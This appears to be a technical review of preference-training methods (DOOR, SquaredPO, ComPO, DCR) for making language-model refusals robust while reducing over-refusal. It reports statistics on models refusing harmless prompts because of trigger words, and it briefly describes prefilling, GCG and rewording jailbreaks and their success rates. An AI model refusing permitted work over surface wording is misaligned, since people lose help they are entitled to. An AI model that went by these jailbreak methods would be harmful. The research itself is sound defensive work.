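DOOR = −log π(c | x, opening of r) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · (log π(r|x) − log π₀(r|x)) )

The first term is SFT on the refusal, with the first few words of the harmful answer placed before it, which trains the model to stop even after it has begun to comply. The second term pushes down the probability of the harmful answer, and this push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Once the answer's log probability has dropped by 4, the downward push is at 24% of its initial strength, while the upward push on the refusal has not weakened. If the two responses shared text, the net push on that text would probably be upward by then.

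The researchers tested DOOR on pairs with little text in common. They took 400 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and a similar benchmark, HEx-PHI. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers. They mixed in 400 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. They also gave the SFT and DPO models in the table the same training on interrupted harmful answers.

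A prefilling attack supplies the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A GCG attack adds a string of characters, found by automated search, to the prompt. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how many supposedly safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Model | Training | Prefilling | GCG | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
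| | SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| | DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 45.6% |
| | DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.6% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| | SFT | 1.0% | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| | DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| | DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 40.7% |

SFT alone achieved nearly all of DOOR's gain against prefilling. DOOR's second term made more difference against GCG, where SFT and DPO performed about equally well. DOOR did little against multi-turn attacks, which still succeeded 48.9% of the time with Llama and 52.5% with Gemma. DPO did better with Gemma, reducing their success rate to 44.6%. A variant that gives more weight to words such as "cannot" resisted all three kinds of attack at least as well as DOOR, but it refused more XSTest prompts (44.0% with each model).

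The XSTest figures are doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe prompts from the benchmark, but it contains only 250. If some of its 200 unsafe prompts were included, the model should have refused them, and a rise in refusals from 41% to 46% could be an improvement. The results support DOOR as a way to make refusals more robust, but they don't show that it avoids over-refusal.

### SquaredPO and the cost of drifting

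DPO's derivation includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The standard penalty averages t log t over responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask what happens with another function f in its place. The loss becomes

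loss = −log σ( β · f′(t_c) − β · f′(t_r) )

where f′ is the derivative of f, and t_c and t_r are the values of t for the chosen and rejected responses. The derivation still works as long as f′(t) falls without limit when t approaches zero.

The standard function, t log t, is lowest at t = 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In every optimal solution to that version, the dataset's responses keep at most 37% of their original probability if some response outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward. A function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above removes this forced fall. This condition is necessary but not sufficient to prevent displacement, which can still happen for other reasons.

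SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1:

SquaredPO = −log σ( β · log(t_c)/t_c − β · log(t_r)/t_r )

This is DPO with β replaced by β/t, so β grows as a response becomes less likely. The researchers expect the larger β to hold the chosen response closer to its starting point. The formula also has a simpler effect, which is to stop training on a pair sooner than DPO does. If the chosen response's log probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6, with β at 0.01 as in the experiments, DPO's σ factor is still 0.49, close to its starting value of 0.5. SquaredPO's is practically zero, so training on the pair stops. Neither the condition nor this early stop depends on how similar the two responses are.

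The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. The chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during DPO's first pass over the data, 99.6% continued to lose probability in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining, but its summaries were not noticeably better than the original model's. Stopping DPO after one pass would have worked just as well. The researchers did not tune SquaredPO's settings, so better ones might improve its results. They also did not test whether it changes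 refusals.

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the loss in a different way, for models that handle images and text. Once a pair reaches a target margin, which is larger for longer responses, the loss pushes less against the rejected response and leaves the chosen response's term unchanged. Some of the rejected responses continue from the opening of the chosen one, so those pairs share text. With the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, the implicit reward of the chosen responses ended near +10, compared with +2 under DPO, and the margin was slightly larger. Implicit rewards start at zero, so even under DPO the chosen responses ended more likely than they began, although their reward had fallen from an earlier peak. ACPO also raised the score on POPE, a test for describing objects that are not in the image, from DPO's 86.9 to 89.2. The training data were private, and the tests did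 not cover refusals.

### A separate procedure for low-margin pairs

Chen and colleagues' ComPO uses random weight changes instead of a pairwise loss on the pairs it treats as difficult, which are those whose two log probabilities under the reference model differ by 3 or less. The main version first runs DPO on all the other pairs, then tries 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer for each batch of difficult pairs. A change passes only if it raises the average log probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones.

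The update combines the directions that passed with the opposites of those that failed, and keeps only the largest entries, about 1% of the output layer in Mistral-7B. If 20% or fewer of the changes pass, the model stays as it is.

Running ComPO on only 100 difficult pairs, after DPO on the easier ones, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.6% with ordinary DPO to 35.8%, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 24.1% to 26.2%. DPO without the difficult pairs scored 32.9% and 23.9%, so including them had done little harm. Mistral also didn't benefit much from keeping them out of the DPO stage. With more random changes per update, ComPO reached 27.0% after DPO on all pairs and 27.1% after DPO on the easier ones. Mistral's score on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, which the researchers link to shorter answers. With a different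 judge and the larger number of random changes, ComPO scored slightly higher than DPO on that benchmark too.

The evidence on likelihood is thin, with checks on only one pair each in Llama and Gemma-2-9B. In the clearest Llama run, the chosen response's log probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728, while the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The changes in Gemma-2-9B were even smaller. These checks show that the procedure can make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely for a single pair, but not that chosen responses stay likely across a dataset.

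A small difference in log probability is also a poor sign of similar wording. Two unrelated answers of the same length can easily have log probabilities within 3 of each other, while one rare word can push a near-identical pair outside that range. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs, but its method instead uses a curriculum to change the order of training.

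### Higher likelihood and better behavior

| Method | What it holds steady | Chosen response's probability | Tested on refusals? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Upward push on the chosen response | Rose in the SORRY-Bench experiment | Yes, unsafe prompts only | Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B; general tests on three others |
| Normalized DPO | Combined probability of the pair | Stayed about level | No | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B |
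| AAO | Nothing directly; shared words count less | Not reported | Yes, harmful prompts only | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| DOOR | Upward push on the refusal | Higher than under DPO | Yes, but with doubtful XSTest figures | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B |
| SquaredPO | Closeness to the reference model | Fell less than under DPO | No | Llama-3-8B |
| ACPO | Chosen response's reward | Higher than under DPO | No | InternVL3, 8B and 14B |
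| ComPO | Direction in which each response moves | Rose slightly in two single-pair checks | No | Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models |

None of these experiments used safety pairs whose responses differ by a small edit, so the argument for using each loss on such pairs is based on its formula and on results from other data.

A model can also become safer while the refusals it was trained on become less likely. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, DPO made the training refusals less likely than they had been in the original model, yet prefilling attacks succeeded far less often than before training. Harmful answers had also become much less likely, and a model can decline in many other ways. DOOR's results suggest that a loss that kept the refusals as likely as before might have made the model even safer.

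The SFT term in the UltraFeedback experiment probably made the chosen responses more likely, because it directly rewards the model for raising their probability, but Im and colleagues do not report those probabilities. Llama's answers got much worse with the term. A chosen response is worth keeping likely only if it is good in itself. For a safety pair, that means a refusal that fits the request, or a helpful answer to a request that only looks harmful.

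## Harmless words that come to set off refusals

A model that rightly refuses one request can wrongly refuse another that uses the same words. In *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but complied when the two words were changed to "bold" and "burst". It also refused to say how to "bomb the test" at school, but answered when asked how to "fail" it. Changing the loss does little to fix this, because the mistake comes from which prompts the training data contains.

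### A model with two features

A model with only two features can already make this mistake. Let s be 1 if a prompt contains wording that is common in harmful training prompts, and 0 otherwise. Let d be 1 if the request is harmful in intent, and 0 otherwise. The model refuses with probability

p = σ(w_s·s + w_d·d + b)

where w_s and w_d are the weights of the two features and b is a general tendency to refuse. All three start at zero, so at first the model refuses everything half of the time. In SFT, each example changes a weight by the learning rate times (y − p) times the value of the feature, where y is 1 if the right response is a refusal and 0 if it is an answer.

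Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the data consists of one harmful prompt, "How do I break into a filing cabinet?", and one harmless prompt. The first training step depends on which harmless prompt the developer picks:

| Harmless prompt | s | d | Change in w_s | Change in w_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: "What is the capital of Peru?" | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Matched: "How do I open a filing cabinet if I lost the key?" | 1 | 0 | +0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | +0.5 |

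The question about Peru has neither feature, so it moves neither weight. The harmful prompt raises both weights by the same amount, and they stay equal however long training continues. b falls, so the model learns to answer the question about Peru, but it would still refuse the question about the lost key roughly 60% of the time.

In the first step, the matched prompt lowers w_s as much as the harmful prompt raises it, so only w_d grows. In later steps the two changes to w_s don't cancel exactly, because the two probabilities move away from 0.5, but the model ends up refusing the harmful prompt and answering the matched one.

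Suppose every matched prompt contains a marker, a word such as "legally" that never occurs in the harmful prompts. The first step then raises w_d by 0.5 and lowers the marker's weight by 0.5. The two weights stay equal and opposite, while w_s and b stay at zero. This model sorts all its training prompts correctly, but it refuses only half of harmful prompts with "legally" added and half of harmless prompts without it.

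In practice, the model may learn to respond almost entirely to the marker, because a single word is much easier to detect than an intention. If harmful intent registers with a strength of 0.2 instead of 1, after the first step it adds only 0.02 to a harmful prompt's score, while the marker lowers a harmless prompt's score by 0.5.

### Planting a trigger on purpose

The experiments that test these ideas most directly used SFT or reinforcement learning, not a pairwise loss. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used SFT to create refusal triggers. Their training set contained 256 harmful prompts built around five keywords, and 1,024 ordinary instructions. In the basic version, every response to a harmful prompt explained what was wrong with the request without saying "I can't help with that." In five other versions, a stock refusal sentence preceded the explanation only when the prompt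 contained one particular keyword.

The researchers then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword. The table shows how many the models answered.

| Keyword in the test prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another keyword (average) | Stock refusals for this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
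| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because those models saw similar numbers of stock refusals. They differ by 6 points for "money" and about 16 for "shoot". Six points is only three prompts out of 50, but all five keywords moved in the expected direction. The harmful prompts were the same in every version, so the extra refusals must come from the link between the word and the stock sentence.

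The wording of the response therefore affects how strongly a trigger forms. When a stock refusal preceded every explanation in training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% after training on explanations alone. Compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6% on one set and stayed at 2% on another. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the explanations also lowered the XSTest figure, to 44%, so the problem is not limited to apologetic phrases. The fixed opening occurred only in the safety data, and a model can learn to produce it in response to anything that resembles a safety prompt.

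Explanations that named the requested action also worked better than generic ones, with 80% of XSTest prompts answered instead of 66%. This supports the suspicion that the human-written refusals in the Index project caused problems partly because they could apply to any question.

### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the researchers looked for triggers in existing safety data instead of planting them. They defined a trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful part is removed. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each prompt, then rewrote the prompt, keeping those events and changing only what was necessary. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, the researchers repeated the process.

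One harmful prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal documents. The rewritten prompt asks how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then produced three versions of the rewritten prompt, each less similar to it than the last. The first is a paraphrase, the second drops one detail, and the third drops several, mentioning an office and documents but no cabinet.

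The table shows how often two models refused these prompts before and after safety training that weighted harmful data at 0.2 and harmless data at 0.8. The Llama 3 model is a version whose earlier safety training had been removed. Llama 2 was trained with prefilled SFT, in which each refusal follows a short, compliant opening.

| Test prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after SFT | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after prefilled SFT |
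|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Paraphrased | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference after training, so the models seem to have associated refusing with the whole situation, here somebody getting documents out of an office, and not just with particular words. The name "refusal trigger" is slightly misleading, since avoiding a few sensitive words would not have helped.

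Part of the drop in the last row of the table existed before training. Llama 2 already refused the original rewritten prompts 19 points more often than the vaguest versions, and training widened that gap to 35 points. Llama 3 started with almost no refusals, so nearly all of its gap came from training.

After SFT with no harmless data, Llama 3 refused 96% to 100% of the prompts at every level. Training on refusals alone tends to make a model refuse nearly everything, so these figures provide little evidence about triggers.

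Refused prompts also resemble the triggers in the model's hidden states. Among ordinary user questions from the Koala dataset, those that Llama 2 refused after training had hidden states closer to the nearest triggers than those it answered. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in several models, where wrongly refused prompts often lay near the border between clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones. Both findings are correlations, but they are consistent with refusals spreading to prompts the model represents similarly.

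### Matched prompts against 22,000 ordinary ones

If unrelated harmless prompts do not change w_s, adding more of them should not help much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this by training on the same harmful data with one of two harmless datasets. The first was Alpaca, about 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and the second was 248 prompts made from the triggers, also with helpful answers.

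The table shows refusals on three sets of harmless prompts and the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts that the models did not refuse. For Llama 2, the harmful prompts came with a prefilling attack.

| Model and method | Harmless data | Koala refused | JailbreakBench, harmless half, refused | OR-Bench, hard subset, refused | SORRY-Bench not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SFT | Before training | 5.0% | 10% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
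| | Alpaca | 57.2% | 96% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| | Matched | 21.1% | 56% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Before training | 3.3% | 6% | 10.4% | 90.7% |
| | Alpaca | 43.3% | 90% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| | Matched | 15.0% | 75% | 51.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Before training | 7.8% | 56% | 4.9% | 47.6% |
| | Alpaca | 33.3% | 92% | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| | Matched | 12.2% | 39% | 55.3% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Before training | 5.0% | 10% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
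| | Alpaca | 6.7% | 67% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| | Matched | 4.4% | 18% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal in all four cases but also reduced safety somewhat. With SFT, the gain clearly outweighed the loss. Llama 3's refusal rate fell by about 40 percentage points on OR-Bench's hard subset, while the share of SORRY-Bench prompts it answered rose by under 7 points. Safety fell more after reinforcement learning, with three times as many SORRY-Bench prompts answered.

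The researchers also write that their method brings refusals of harmless prompts below the level before training. Their results mostly contradict this. The matched data limited the increase in refusals from safety training but usually did not eliminate it. In the two SFT runs, the refusal rate was higher than before training on every benchmark except a set of school mathematics problems, which Qwen never refused before or after training. In the other two runs, the rate fell below the starting level only twice. Llama 2 refused fewer harmless JailbreakBench prompts (39%, down from 56%), and Llama 3 refused slightly fewer Koala prompts after reinforcement learning, probably by a single prompt.

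The Alpaca results are also suspiciously bad. After SFT with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96% of the school mathematics problems. Refusal triggers probably don't explain this, because the problems have little in common with harmful prompts, and training on 22,000 answered instructions should have taught the model to answer them. The settings may have let the refusals dominate training, in which case the comparison exaggerates the advantage of matched data.

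A smaller experiment avoids this problem by changing only how closely the harmless training prompts resemble the harmful ones. Llama 3 refused 21% of Koala questions after training with the original rewritten prompts, 55% with versions that dropped one detail, and 60% with the vaguest versions. Its rates of failure to refuse on SORRY-Bench were 8.0%, 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. This is the study's best evidence for close matching, although it is surprising that dropping one detail made so much difference to unrelated questions.

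All of these rates come from searching responses for typical refusal phrases. This method misses refusals in unusual words and counts harmless apologies as refusals.

### When the harmless prompts share a marker

The filing-cabinet example shows how a marker can get into matched data. GPT-4o had to make the request clearly harmless, and did so partly by adding "legally and securely". The version with one detail dropped still contains "securely", and the vaguest one contains "safely". One example can't show how common such words were. The researchers did not test for the problem, which they could have done by adding "legally" to harmful prompts and removing it from harmless ones.

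*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a benchmark. The instructions ruled out harmless prompts with an openly protective purpose, such as asking about security measures to prevent a crime, because models recognize these as safe and refuse almost none of them. Models refused about 18–20% of prompts that used the same sensitive words with a more ambiguous purpose. A harmless prompt that no model refuses is also a poor choice for training, since it corrects no mistake and may teach the model to rely on the protective wording.

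Single words can also make a model less cautious. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how much individual words contribute to refusals, and identifies "courage words", such as "poetic" and "whimsical", that have this effect when added to an otherwise unchanged request. If a developer's harmless training prompts all mention poems or stories, training on them could create more courage words.

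Varying the harmless contexts makes it harder for any one word to become a marker for refusal. *Safety for Whom?* placed "shoot" in competitive games, "morphine" in academic chemistry, "attack" in an election campaign and "liquidate assets" in venture capital. A later section covers its tests on held-out pairs with a shared subject.

### Finding the words by masking them

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *DeShortcut-Align*, they argue that safety training teaches these models to use two shortcuts, sensitive words and the chat template, which is the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. A model that relies on the template refuses a harmful prompt inside it but may comply when the template is removed.

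The researchers followed these shortcuts through reinforcement learning and describe three phases:

- In the first 40 steps, rewards and over-refusal rise together, and the model's safety depends more and more on the template.
- From step 40 to step 100, the model depends less on the template, but over-refusal keeps rising while rewards are already close to their maximum.
- After about 100 steps, the training signal fades and behavior changes little.

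They attribute the second phase to sensitive words. The curves alone can't establish this, because a model becoming more cautious for any other reason would produce the same pattern. The third phase has a clearer cause. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every response is a refusal and earns full reward, the model has no difference to learn from, even if it refused for the wrong reason.

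Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a linear model of a simple shortcut and a complex intent. The shortcut looks nearly the same in every harmful prompt, while intent takes many forms, so updates for the shortcut are less noisy and the model learns it first. In mathematics, the right answers vary too much for a shortcut to predict, so errors remain and training continues. Refusals are nearly all alike, so the shortcut soon predicts them and the error vanishes before the model has learned much about intent. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition, not a proof. The explanation also suggests why matched harmless prompts help, since they bring the error back whenever the model refuses because of the shortcut.

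To find the sensitive words, the researchers mask one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the model's refusal changes in probability. The token sensitivity score of token i is

TSS(i) = | average over t of [ log π(t | prompt with i masked) − log π(t | full prompt) ] |

where t runs over the tokens of a refusal that the model has already written. The model's earlier reasoning stays fixed, and the final score is an average over three versions of the template. Because of the absolute value, a token scores highly whether masking it makes the refusal less likely or more likely.

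The score does not distinguish words that make a request harmful from words that merely accompany harm. In a prompt about insider trading, the top tokens included "unpublished" and "reveal", but also "Begin" and "sought". The score also leaves out any influence that passes through the reasoning, and the prompt's wording may not matter much once the reasoning has concluded that the request is harmful.

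GPT-4o then wrote a harmless prompt of similar length using up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, but no more than half of the original prompt's tokens. The insider-trading prompt became a request for help with a conference talk on market research. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the helpful answers. For SFT, the researchers added 627 such prompts to 1,000 harmful ones. For reinforcement learning with the 7-billion-parameter model, they added 220 to 400, and a judge model gave no reward for refusing them. A separate consistency loss term trained the model to refuse harmful prompts even when it could not attend to the template.

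The table shows the results for that model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Over-refusal is the average over 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including XSTest. Answers with needless warnings count as refusals.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmful prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| SFT with harmless prompts built on random words | 35.3% | 80.2% |
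| SFT with harmless prompts built on high-scoring words | 28.0% | 85.9% |
| The same, with the consistency term | 33.7% | 86.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 99.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with harmless prompts built on high-scoring words | 28.7% | 98.4% |
| The same, with the consistency term | 31.0% | 97.1% |

The harmless prompts account for the whole drop in over-refusal, and the drop is slightly larger without the consistency term. With reinforcement learning, these prompts cut over-refusal by 46 points and lowered resistance to harmful prompts by only 1.5 points, so the model became much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. With SFT, the improvement came with a larger loss of safety.

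Harmless prompts that shared randomly picked words with the harmful prompts gave nearly two-thirds of the SFT improvement. Picking the words by masking score helped further, especially by preserving more of the model's safety. The experiment has no run with the same number of unrelated harmless prompts, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on the shared wording.

Liu and colleagues also built 150 harmless prompts from the sensitive words in 150 jailbreak prompts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. With the full method, it resisted 98.0% and refused 32.7%. The first result is strong evidence of over-refusal based on surface features. The improvement is less conclusive because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same procedure, so a model could also do well by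 learning GPT-4o's usual ways of making a request harmless.

A model could learn that academic language makes a request acceptable, because GPT-4o worked from a fixed list of safe contexts, such as education, fiction, security work and medicine. Many jailbreaks exploit this weakness. The evidence is mixed. After SFT with the full method, resistance to one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 84.8% to 76.0%, but resistance to PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request, rose from 70% to 86%.

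### What should carry over to DPO

The two-feature model works for DPO with a small change. Suppose a refusal and an answer are the only two possible responses. Then

log π(refusal|x) − log π(answer|x) = w_s·s + w_d·d + b

and the margin of a harmful pair, whose chosen response is the refusal, is the change in this score since training began. For a harmless pair the sign is reversed. Each pair changes a weight in proportion to β · σ(−β · margin) times the feature's value. Harmful pairs alone, or with unrelated harmless pairs, therefore raise w_s and w_d equally, as in SFT. Adding a matched harmless pair cancels the first push on w_s, and a marker causes the same trouble as before.

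The SFT and DPO losses differ when the model already has a trigger. If it refuses both the harmful prompt and its harmless twin 90% of the time, SFT pushes w_s up by 0.1 for the harmful prompt and down by 0.9 for the harmless one, so the trigger starts to weaken at once. In DPO every margin starts at zero, so the two pushes cancel at first, and the trigger weakens only after the harmful pair's margin has grown. A developer who uses DPO to remove an existing trigger should therefore include more harmless pairs than harmful ones. The Apertus data happened to have over 90% harmless pairs, and DPO did reduce refusals of harmless twins.

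This model has only two responses, so it leaves out likelihood displacement, in which probability moves to a third. It also assumes that the language model can already distinguish intent from wording. The next section uses gradients to discuss why this is difficult.

More general theory also indicates that the composition of the data matters more than its size. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in a model that separates features that determine which response is better from spurious features that only accompany them. A spurious feature gains weight if it predicts the chosen response directly or is correlated with a feature that does. Both conditions depend only on the distribution of the data, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help.

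Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, with each response marked as chosen half of the time. Training on a tie pushes the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the current difference in implicit reward between the two responses. A tie therefore has no effect if the model is indifferent, and the most useful ties tend to be those where the model wrongly has a strong preference. A tie between refusing and answering would be wrong for a harmless request, because answering is better. But by the same reasoning, matched prompts that the model currently refuses are probably more useful than ones it already answers.

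A model trained with DPO can also learn markers in the responses, as Olmo did from pairs in which one model wrote the chosen response and another wrote the rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that ranking accuracy differed by about 27% between training on pairs from two fixed models and training on pairs from a larger pool, and attributes the gap to such markers. In a safety dataset, having the same model write both the chosen refusal for the harmful prompt and the rejected refusal for its harmless twin would remove this cue.

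Wu and colleagues provide a direct test with DPO. They had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite prompts to add sensitive words, misleading contexts or strong emotions, and kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was most inclined to refuse and that GPT-4o judged harmless. For 3,000 prompts, GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. The researchers combined these with harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Core, the dataset they had started from, and trained Llama with either SFT or DPO. A GPT model counted the refusals:

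| Training | JailbreakV attacks refused | HarmBench prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | New trigger-filled prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% | 10% | 66% |
| SFT on TRIDENT-Core alone | 81% | 100% | 55% | 98% |
| SFT with the harmless prompts added | 74% | 96% | 7% | 25% |
| DPO with the harmless prompts added | 67% | 95% | 5% | 23% |

After DPO, the model refused fewer harmless prompts and more jailbreak prompts than the original model. Compared with SFT on the same prompts, DPO led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless prompts but noticeably fewer refusals of jailbreaks. DPO therefore seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general than SFT did, rather than better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

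The result shows that harmless prompts full of sensitive words can reduce over-refusal under a pairwise loss. It doesn't show that the harmless prompts need to match the harmful ones, because Wu and colleagues compared different sources of harmless prompts only with SFT. Testing this would require running DPO twice on the same harmful pairs, once with matched harmless pairs and once with the same number of unrelated harmless pairs. Adding "legally" to the harmful test prompts would then show whether each model still refuses them.

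## Separating harmful from harmless-looking prompts before refusal training

If a language model can barely distinguish intent from wording, it treats a harmful prompt and a similarly worded harmless one as almost the same input, so training on either changes its response to both. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to this problem. Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), first trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, then trains it to refuse using SFT. Neither stage uses preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about DPO.

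Lu and colleagues first repeated an established recipe, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, on the base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts, but they also refused more seemingly harmful prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. The refusal rate on these harmless prompts eventually passed 20%.

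The researchers also tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was to refuse three prompts during training. "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" is harmful, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" only sounds harmful, and the third asks how a hurricane forms. The refusal probabilities for the first two rose and fell together. Even for the hurricane prompt, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. These figures are rough because they are sums of the probabilities of overlapping phrases, such as "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with".

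### How training on one prompt changes the response to another

All prompts share the model's weights. For any prompt, one can work out how much a small change in each weight would alter the score of each possible first token. If the results for two prompts are similar, a training step that raises the score of "Sorry" for one also raises it for the other. Lu and colleagues use a formula from Ren and Sutherland to describe this. After a small training step on prompt x with response y, the log probabilities for another prompt x′ change by approximately

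−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

where

- η is the learning rate;
- G(x, y) is how the training loss changes with the score of each token for x;
- K(x′, x) converts a push on the scores for x into a change in the scores for x′;
- A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities.

K multiplies the two prompts' sensitivities to each weight and adds the results. If training changes only the token vectors, K reduces to h·h′, the dot product of the prompts' hidden states, which underlies the interference between prompts that Razin and colleagues described.

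Lu and colleagues divide the overall size of K(x′, x) by that of K(x′, x′) to get a single measure. A value near 1 means that training on x moves the scores for x′ about as strongly as training on x′ itself would. They compute the measure only for the first token, which largely determines whether a response is a refusal, and average it over 25 harmful and 25 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts. They describe the measure between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts as "particularly high" and "relatively stable" throughout refusal training, but show the values only in a plot.

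The paper concludes that standard SFT does not make harmful and seemingly harmful prompts less similar. But its SFT data contained no seemingly harmful prompts, so nothing in that data trained the model to treat the two differently. The similarity measure also has no sign, so a high value doesn't show whether training on one prompt makes refusing the other more or less likely. It depends on how large the gradients are as well as how well they align, which may explain why ordinary prompts were more similar to seemingly harmful ones than to each other. The rise in refusals on both kinds of prompt is stronger evidence that training a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse seemingly harmful ones.

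### Contrast first, refusal second

DCR works as follows:

1. The developer collects 250 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from Anthropic's preference data. The contrast between them requires only the labels, not responses.
2. The model processes the prompts up to a middle layer (13 in the Qwen models, 15 in Llama). The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
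3. A contrastive loss, Circle loss, pulls prompts with the same label together and pushes prompts with different labels apart. The layers after the chosen one stay frozen. A small additional loss term helps to preserve the model's general ability. This stage lasts two or three passes over the data and takes less than a minute.
4. The model then goes through the refusal training described above, with 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the contrastive set.

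With the researchers' settings, the contrastive loss for one prompt is

log( 1 + Σₙ exp(16 · max(0, sₙ − 0.25)²) · Σₚ exp(16 · max(0, 0.75 − sₚ)²) )

where sₙ is its similarity to a prompt with the other label and sₚ its similarity to a prompt with the same label. A harmful and a seemingly harmful prompt with a similarity of 0.9 add about 860 to the first sum, while a pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds only 1.04. The loss therefore concentrates on the prompts that the model distinguishes least.

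The contrastive stage substantially lowered K between harmful and seemingly harmful XSTest prompts. However, the seemingly harmful prompts were all in the contrastive training data, so this doesn't show that the separation extends to new prompts. Lu and colleagues also give a proof that reducing similarity at the middle layer reduces K. One step assumes that the product of two gradients' lengths is at most their inner product, when it is always at least as large, so the measured drop supports the method better than the theorem does.

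### Results beyond XSTest

The researchers compared DCR with refusal training alone and with a version that added the XSTest prompts to the SFT data. They also tested SCANS and Surgical, two methods that adjust a trained model's hidden states to make it refuse less or more.

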